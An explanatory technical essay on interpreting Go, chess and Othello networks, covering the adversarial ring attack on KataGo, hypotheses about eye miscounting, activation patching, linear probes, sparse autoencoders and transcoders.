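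The rows show that retraining protects against known attacks much better than against new ones. They don't show a steady trend, since the adversaries differ. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network makes a larger ring than earlier adversaries did, a difference that hardly matters to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learn about one type of ring doesn't transfer smoothly to others.

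*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. This network significantly reduced the adversary's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe this kind of hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

These results predate the transformers that KataGo's main run adopted in 2026, so they don't show how vulnerable its newest networks are. Shin Jin-seo's two handicap wins in July 2026 apparently didn't involve the ring attack.

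### Why game records wouldn't reveal it

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. A collection with one position from each of 10,000 games would therefore contain fewer than ten such rings, probably far fewer, because each ring exists for only part of its game.

Even a much larger collection might not help. Suppose a channel counts a group's eyes, and counts the single eye of a ring group twice. Its value is then 2, the same as for an ordinary group with two eyes. Groups with three or four eyes have higher values and fill the top of the list, so the miscounted ring position falls in the middle of the range, among millions of correct values.

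Sampling positions at random from each level of activation showed that the capture detector misses ataris at the edge, but it is unlikely to turn up large encircling groups, because they are so rare. The researcher has to suspect that these groups matter and deliberately add positions that contain them.

### Counting around a ring

Wu's explanation for the failure starts from the fact that a 3×3 convolution passes information only between neighbouring points. To count something along a group, each stone could add its own contribution to the total it receives from one neighbour and pass the sum on to the next. Write $e_i$ for the part of an eye next to stone $i$, and $m_t(i)$ for the total at that stone after $t$ steps. With $m_0=0$,

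$$m_t(i)=e_i+m_{t-1}(i-1)$$

On a chain with two ends, the total stops growing once the contribution from the first stone has reached the last. On a ring of $n$ stones, the contributions keep going round, and after $T$ steps

$$m_T(i)=\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}e_{i-s}$$

where the numbering starts again after stone $n$. A ring around a 5×5 area has 24 stones. If it has a single eye, the total is 1 after 24 steps and 2 after 48, which is within the depth of a 40-block network. A network that counted this way would credit the ring with two eyes and treat it as alive.

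(This is a simplified version. In a real network each layer learns its own filters, and the count needn't be a whole number.)

To avoid the error, the network would have to keep track of which stones it has already counted. Wu thinks this is harder to learn, and that large rings are too rare in training to make it worthwhile. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, aren't a problem because they are common and a few layers can recognise the whole shape.

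He supports the explanation with edited positions. Breaking the ring usually corrects the network's evaluation, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. KataGo's estimates also changed greatly within two months of adding ring positions to its training, which fits the idea that it had seen too few of them.

The vision transformer is evidence against part of this account, because it has the same weakness even though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions aren't the cause and suggest that self-play training may be. Wu had said earlier that a transformer might or might not have the problem. The part of his explanation about rare training examples could still be right, since a transformer trained on its own games would also see very few rings.

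### Why Wu would study eyes first

Wu first described the error as counting liberties several times, but later recommended looking at eyes. One reason is that a network only needs to count eyes up to two, whereas the liberties that matter in a fight depend on each player's goals. A unit related to eyes should therefore be easier to recognise than one related to liberties.

The other reason is that miscounting eyes should have a more consistent effect than miscounting liberties. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes are almost always alive, whatever surrounds them, so a network that counts one eye twice should be confidently wrong about whether the group is alive. The effect of counting too many liberties would vary with the position, because even a group with 15 liberties is dead if it has no eyes and every group around it has two.

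Wu's tests suggested that the networks misjudge eyes on rings in the same way. The positions he added to KataGo's training include groups that differ only in their number of liberties, and others that differ in their number of eyes that look false but are real. The eye filter from the first section would get some of these eyes wrong, because opposing stones on two diagonals don't make an eye false if the stones around it are connected the long way round the ring.

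### Channels M4 and K15

Nobody appears to have traced the failure to particular units. A group working on the same project as Du investigated a problem related to liberty counting in Leela Zero but made little progress. The closest attempt is an appendix to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which compares KataGo's activations on pairs of nearly identical boards.

In each pair, one board has a complete ring and the other an incomplete one. The researchers changed the colour of one or two stones, or moved one stone by a single intersection. These changes leave the best moves and the safety of every group the same, and alter the score by no more than a point. For two of the pairs, in which the ring is doomed, they report that many KataGo networks evaluate the two boards very differently.

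Two of the 256 channels in layer 26, labelled M4 and K15, differed strongly between the boards, across the whole board. They also differed between the 2022 network and a retrained one on the same ring position. Neither channel stood out in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the change didn't affect it. In a third pair, with a ring group that was safe anyway, the difference was visible but fainter.

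These channels may not be the cause. The retrained network starts to diverge from the old one several layers earlier, around layer 21, and the researchers say the channels may only reflect an earlier error. For example, M4 and K15 could represent who is winning. KataGo's pooling adds the same number at every point, so one would expect a board-wide summary to produce a difference across the whole board.

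Four test boards would help distinguish between the possible labels. All four would have the same surrounded group and the same player to move.

| Board | Real eyes | Eyes counted twice on a ring | Complete ring | Group expected to live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ring, one eye | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken ring, one eye | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete ring, two eyes | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken ring, two eyes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

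The last column follows KataGo's mistaken estimate. Of the four labels, it fits M4 and K15 best, because breaking the ring should then matter much less when the group is safe. But the incomplete ring in the third pair lacked only one stone, and KataGo may treat it almost like a complete one, which would also explain the fainter difference.

The set should include rings of several sizes, since retraining on one type didn't protect against others. It should also include pairs of positions with no ring, where a single stone changes KataGo's estimate by the same amount. If M4 and K15 respond just as strongly to those pairs, they aren't specific to rings.

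The researcher could then use activation patching to test the channels' effect. This means running the board with the complete ring, but replacing both channels' activations with those from the board with the broken ring. If KataGo's estimate became realistic, that would mean the error reaches the output through these channels. To find where the error starts, the researcher could repeat this in earlier layers at points along the ring. If Wu is right, the effect of breaking the ring should spread from stone to stone around it, not straight across the middle.

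### One neuron, several text collections

A researcher who searched only game records might label a channel differently from one who searched only ring positions. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in a language network (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). A neuron in their study is a single number in the network's internal representation of a text. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most in each of four text collections. The sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but those from another could have a quite different one.

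They attribute this partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow part of possible English, and partly to the network giving similar sentences similar representations. The top sentences may therefore resemble one another because their representations are close together, even if the neuron doesn't represent their shared theme.

Both causes could apply to Go. Self-play games between strong networks contain few long ladders and almost no large rings, while beginners' games and collections of capturing problems contain other shapes. Keeping a separate top-activating list for each collection would be sensible, because the largest collection can crowd out the rest in a merged list. A label that fits every list is more credible, but it could still fail on a type of position that no collection contains.

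### Natural examples and synthesised ones

Another approach is to construct an input that excites the unit instead of searching a collection for one. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw either natural or synthesised images that strongly activated a channel of an image classifier, then had to choose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 92% of the time with natural images and 82% with synthesised ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

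Synthesised images were therefore useful, but less so than natural examples found by a simple search. The new photographs were also ordinary ones, so the experiment measured how well people could predict a channel's response to familiar kinds of input. By analogy, real positions may be the better guide to how a Go unit behaves in normal games, but the experiment provides little evidence about which method would reveal its behaviour on a ring.

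### Synthesising a position with fractional stones

Gradient ascent repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises a unit's value. It needs small steps, which the blended intersections in hakuseki's proposal allow. In terms of the player to move, let $\pi_k(p)$ be the share of state $k$ (own stone, opponent's stone or empty) at point $p$. A softmax over three adjustable numbers $\theta_k(p)$ keeps the total at 1, and the update is

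$$\theta_k(p)\leftarrow\theta_k(p)+\eta\,\pi_k(p)\Big(G_k(p)-\sum_l\pi_l(p)\,G_l(p)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $G_k(p)$ is the input gradient for state $k$, which is 0 for "empty" if the network has no plane for it.

For the capture detector, suppose every share starts at ⅓. Then $z=1+\tfrac43-5\approx-2.7$, so the ReLU is off and the ascent never starts. If the ascent uses the gradient of $z$ instead, the number for an opponent's stone in the centre rises by ⅔ of a step, and the number for an own stone on each adjacent point rises by 2/9. Repeating the update leads to the impossible board from the second section, with own stones on all four sides. The other 356 points stay at ⅓, because the unit doesn't depend on them. Rounding them to real stones would add a random pattern that a viewer might mistake for part of the explanation.

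In a deeper network, the best fractional board may not correspond to anything on a real one. For example, if $s$ is the share of an own stone at some point, two ReLUs can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-\tfrac12)$$

This response is ½ for half a stone but 0 for an empty point or a whole stone. Gradient ascent would find the half stone, even though the unit outputs 0 on every legal board. Training on whole stones does not penalize such a response.

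A fractional stone also doesn't mean "there may be a stone here". In *Using AI to study general board positions*, pwaldron proposed spreading one stone over five neighbouring points to tell a network roughly where Black is strong. Another player in the thread, xela, expected strange side effects, and nobody reported trying it. If an opponent's stone has one own neighbour and two half neighbours, the capture detector gives 0. Replacing each half neighbour with either a whole stone or an empty point produces four real boards, for which the detector gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, an average of ¼. To represent uncertainty about a stone, it is safer to run several real boards and average the results.

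hakuseki proposed searching over whole stones if the fractional positions made no sense. Each of the 361 points has two other possible states, so trying every change to a single point takes 722 passes through the network. The researcher keeps the best change that leaves every chain with a liberty, and repeats. For Leela Zero, the simplest choice is to copy each board into all eight time steps, as if the position had not changed.

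The resulting positions would contain only whole stones and no captured chains, but they could still look unlike positions from any game. The search is also unlikely to build a ring from an empty board, because most of the 24 stones would not affect the count until the ring was nearly complete. Starting from a broken ring and allowing only a few changes would be more promising.

Another option is to train a program similar to the adversary, but to maximise a unit's value instead of to win. The adversary reached its ring positions by playing legal moves against KataGo, so every position the new program found in the same way could also occur in a game. However, training it would take far more computation than gradient ascent.

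## Concepts spread over many channels

The tests proposed for M4 and K15 would be hard to interpret if both channels were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated patterns. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers have found polysemantic units in artificial networks and brains, and argue that networks don't naturally divide into individual neurons. If so, a layer can contain a concept that no single channel tracks.

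### One concept in two channels

Suppose two channels respond both to stones in atari and to stones on the edge of the board. Let $A$ be 1 for a stone in atari and $E$ be 1 for a stone on the edge, and otherwise 0. The channels compute

$$h_1=3E+A,\qquad h_2=3E+1-A$$

| Stone | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1-h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the edge, in atari | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| On the edge, safe | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| In the middle, in atari | 1 | 0 | 1 |
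| In the middle, safe | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The top-activating positions of $h_1$ all show ataris on the edge, so a viewer would probably label the channel "atari on the edge". But a safe stone on the edge has a value of 3, and an atari in the middle only 1. If the four kinds of stone are equally common, a random stone in atari has a higher $h_1$ than a random safe one 75% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.75. For $h_2$ the AUC is 0.25. The difference $h_1-h_2$ perfectly separates stones in atari from safe ones.

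All three inspection methods work on such a sum as well. The researcher can rank positions by $\sum_k w_k a_k$, where $a_k$ is the value of channel $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, or draw the sum over the board. Its input gradient is the same weighted sum of the channels' gradients:

$$\nabla\Big(\sum_k w_k a_k\Big)=\sum_k w_k\,\nabla a_k$$

The difficulty is finding the weights. A linear probe learns them from labelled examples while the network itself stays fixed. For a concept that is either present or absent, the usual choice is logistic regression:

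$$P(\text{concept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k a_k)}}$$

If the concept describes the whole position, the probe can use every unit in a layer. In Leela Zero that would be 256 × 361 = 92,416 weights, enough to memorise many positions, so the probe has to be tested on games it wasn't fitted to.

### Go terms in players' comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from written comments on games. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move, and used the 9,524 games on 19×19 boards, which had 458,182 comments. For each position, the probe had to predict whether the comment contained a particular Go term.

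Tomlin and colleagues probed two policy networks. The first learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu on a public Go server, just below the amateur dan grades. The second is ELF OpenGo. They fitted a separate probe to every layer, including the raw board, and reported the best layer's average AUC over ten splits of the data.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
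|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Separating two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The scores depend on the commenters as well as the networks. Players rarely mention an atari that both sides can see, and they discuss kos that aren't on the board. An AUC of 0.73 is therefore no evidence that ELF OpenGo tracks atari poorly. "Up" scores low because it is also an ordinary English word.

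Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly from the stones. With these labels, the average AUC was 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the 30 terms. Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns.

The rule-based patterns were easiest to read in early layers, which makes sense because simple rules can find them on the raw board. The terms were easiest to read in middle to late layers, though in ELF OpenGo the scores fell in the final layers. This suggests that the networks compute something related to the terms that isn't obvious from the stones.

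Two comparisons support this. The imitation network predicted the terms significantly better than an untrained network with the same structure, and in both networks the Go terms were more predictable than 60 ordinary words. But the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89 in the two networks, higher than "ko" in both, presumably because players use it more in certain kinds of position. A word can therefore score high because of something that tends to accompany it, and this could be true of "ko" as well.

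### Chess concepts during training

Chess researchers can avoid noisy comments because conventional chess programs contain code for many human concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used this code to label positions with concepts ranging from a passed pawn (one that no opposing pawn can stop) to a complete evaluation. AlphaZero learned only from self-play, so any human concept in it had to come from the game itself.

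They fitted probes to every block of the network at many stages of training, then plotted how accurately a probe could read each concept at each depth and stage. They call these what-when-where plots. Many concepts were easier to read from the inner layers than from the input, which suggests that the network computes relevant information. Many also appeared at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results.

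McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict the network's evaluation from sets of concepts. Early in training, material (the pieces each side has) was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important only much later.

They also examined activations without choosing concepts in advance. One method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the channels by a number of patterns that can only add to one another:

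$$a_k(p)\approx\sum_r u_r(p)\,c_{rk},\qquad u_r(p)\ge 0,\; c_{rk}\ge 0$$

Here $u_r$ is a map over the board and $c_{rk}$ is how much pattern $r$ contributes to channel $k$. Some of the patterns were related to the choice of move.

Another method measures the covariance between a single neuron's activation and each number in the input. For a unit that is always 0 or 1, this is

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(a,x_c(p)\big)=P(a=1)\,\Big[P\big(x_c(p)=1\mid a=1\big)-P\big(x_c(p)=1\big)\Big]$$

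In effect, this compares the positions that activate the unit with the average position. Because it uses the whole collection, it avoids the blank maps that gradients give for silent units. But it also picks up stones that tend to be nearby without affecting the unit. Suppose the capture detector fires at a given point in 1% of positions, and the player to move has a stone on one diagonal in 60% of those positions and in 30% of all positions. The covariance is 0.01 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.003, even though the detector has no weight on the diagonal and the gradient there is zero.

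### Readable but not necessarily used

A probe can read information that has no effect on the network's move. Suppose an early block copies the opponent's stones into a channel, and every later weight on that channel is zero. A probe could read the stones perfectly from that channel, but erasing it would not change the move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

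Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes of Leela Chess Zero could predict the squares of the opponent's next moves when the network was given only the current position of a puzzle. But in activation patching, those squares had no significant direct effect unless they were also squares of the player's own moves. The network may not use this information, or it may use it too indirectly for patching to show.

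Pálsson tested the link more generally in his thesis. He compared how accurately probes could read various concepts with how important those concepts were to the program, and found only a moderate correlation. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would mean that probe accuracy explains only a quarter of the variation in importance. A list of readable concepts is therefore a poor guide to which ones matter most for the network's play.

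To test whether a network uses a concept, a researcher can change the activations in the direction the probe has found. If $w$ is the vector of weights and $t$ the desired value of the weighted sum, the smallest such change is

$$a'=a-\frac{w\cdot a-t}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

In the two-channel example, changing the sum from 1 to −1 turns an edge stone in atari from (4, 3) into (3, 4), the values for a safe edge stone. The rest of the network would then treat the stone as safe. In a trained network, the changed values may not match those of any real position as closely, which makes a change in the output harder to interpret.

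### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only concepts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without labels. It converts the channel values at a point into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the original values from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d f+b_d$$

Its training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

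The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features, so most features stay at zero. The columns of $W_d$ normally have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns.

The autoencoder can therefore separate more patterns than there are channels. Suppose atari produces the channel values (1, 0), a ko produces (0, 1) and a ladder produces (1, 1), so both channels are polysemantic. The autoencoder could represent (1, 1) as atari plus ko, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or as a ladder alone, with a penalty of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. It uses the ladder because that penalty is lower. This is usually correct if atari and ko rarely occur together at the same point, but when they do, the autoencoder detects a ladder that isn't there.

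The penalty is also smaller when one feature represents two patterns that usually occur together than when each has its own feature. The autoencoder may therefore describe a position accurately in terms that no player would choose.

### Nine of 180 board features

OthelloGPT is a useful test of this because researchers know what they hope to find. In Othello, a player who encloses a line of opposing discs turns them over to their own colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves in random games, without ever seeing a board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that linear probes can read from the network's activations whether each square is empty, the mover's or the opponent's, with about 99.4% accuracy. Other researchers have changed the network's next move by editing this internal representation of the board.

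Cao and colleagues cite an early attempt from 2024 in which a sparse autoencoder trained on OthelloGPT found only 9 of 180 board features that probes could read. A feature counted if its AUC was above 0.9, and all nine only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. Using earlier layers and separate weights for the encoder and decoder later raised the number to 33.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) then introduced a set of board-game tests for sparse autoencoders and a training method called p-annealing, which replaces $f_i$ in the penalty with $f_i^p$ and gradually lowers $p$ below 1. As $p$ falls, the penalty depends more on how many features are active and less on how strongly they activate.

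Cao and colleagues used two of these tests to compare eight kinds of autoencoder, each with 8,192 features. Both tests use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each property of each square. It reached only about 0.5, but the way the test handles empty squares limits it to 0.667. Board reconstruction labels each feature with the properties that almost always hold when it is active, then combines the labels of all active features to rebuild the board. The eight autoencoders scored between 0.464 and 0.938.

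The best reconstruction scores are high because narrow features can complement one another. Suppose four features each cover a different quarter of the positions in which a square holds the mover's disc, and are inactive otherwise. Each has an F1 of only 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.4, but together they identify the disc every time. The early count of nine may therefore have understated how much of the board the features contained, even though few individual features matched a square.

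Features become harder to match to simple rules in later layers. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) fitted a small decision tree to each feature from a six-layer network that plays Othello on a 6×6 board. The table shows the share of features that a tree described almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99).

| Method | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
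| Sparse autoencoder | 35.8% | 6.8% |
| Transcoder | 58.1% | 1.8% |

(A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but predicts the output of part of the network from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations.)

The network kept almost all its accuracy with these replacements, so poor training of the autoencoders probably doesn't explain the decline. Zhang found that 13–20% of features needed concepts that weren't in the list of rules. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also found simpler patterns early in OthelloGPT, such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers reflected changes to the discs.

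### Recent work on chess networks

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder features are significantly easier to interpret than sparse autoencoder features, and some of the latest chess studies use transcoders. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chess players to rate how consistent each unit's activations were, from 1 to 5. The players didn't know which kind of unit they were rating. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and ordinary neurons 2.05.

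Consistent examples don't prove that a label is right, so Lin and colleagues checked some labels with rules. One feature was active on every square with an opposing knight and on no others. Another seemed to detect checkmate threats by the opposing queen. Its label fitted 67% of its activations, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases the label describes. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several narrower features.

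Lin and colleagues also tested the causal effects of features by subtracting their contributions. In one position, the network gave a checkmating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced this to the network overestimating defensive needs connected with the pawn on g2, which biased it towards a more cautious move. This explanation is more specific than a map of important pieces could provide, but it concerns a single position.

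*Chessformer* (2026) trained transcoders with 8,192 features on a network that keeps a separate set of activations for each square. Many features corresponded to forks or pins and were most active on the squares involved. It shows the top-activating positions for the first 20 features of each layer, which is a fairer sample than the clearest ones. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on Maia-2, a network that imitates players of different strengths, and used the features to influence its play. It first averaged the activations over eight parts of the network's representation, so its features describe whole positions and can't be drawn over the board.

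No comparable study of a Go network seems to have appeared yet. The data would be easy to collect, since every point of every position provides a list of channel values. But an autoencoder that treats each point separately would have trouble with shifted channels. In Leela Zero, channels 166 and 24 both highlight good moves, but 24 does so one row lower. Because the two channels mark the same move at different points, the autoencoder would probably need two features for one concept. Aligning the channels first, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban, would avoid this.

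### The case for channels

As with Wu's pooled channels, the ReLU somewhat favors keeping a concept in a single channel. Suppose two channels have the values (1, −1) before the ReLU and (1, 0) after it. If the network stored their sum and difference instead, the values would be (0, 2), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Converting these back gives (1, −1), not (1, 0), so mixing the channels changes what the network computes.

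This argument is stronger for Leela Zero than for OthelloGPT or the chess transformers. Leela Zero applies a ReLU to its main set of channels after every block, while a transformer doesn't apply one to the shared activations that its blocks add to. The transformer results may therefore understate how useful channels are in older Go networks. Those results are more relevant to KataGo's new transformers.

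However, the ReLU doesn't guarantee readable units. The neurons that Lin and colleagues' players rated poorly also pass through an activation function one at a time. But Zhang cites a study in which small decision trees described nearly half the neurons in one layer of OthelloGPT reasonably well. In Go, Leela Zero's persistent channels and most of Wu's pooled channels were readable without a probe or autoencoder.

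If code can label a concept, as it can for atari, a researcher can test whether one channel is enough by comparing its AUC with that of a probe that uses all the channels. If the two are close, inspecting the single channel is simpler and loses little. If the probe is much better, as in the two-channel example (an AUC of 1 against 0.75), it is better to inspect the probe's weighted sum of channels. A sparse probe, the kind McGrath and colleagues used, also shows roughly how many channels the concept needs, because it is trained with a penalty of $\lambda\sum_k|w_k|$ that pushes unnecessary weights to zero.

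The comparison has to be repeated for each block because, in Leela Zero, the information about ladder breakers is concentrated in channel 118 for only a few blocks.
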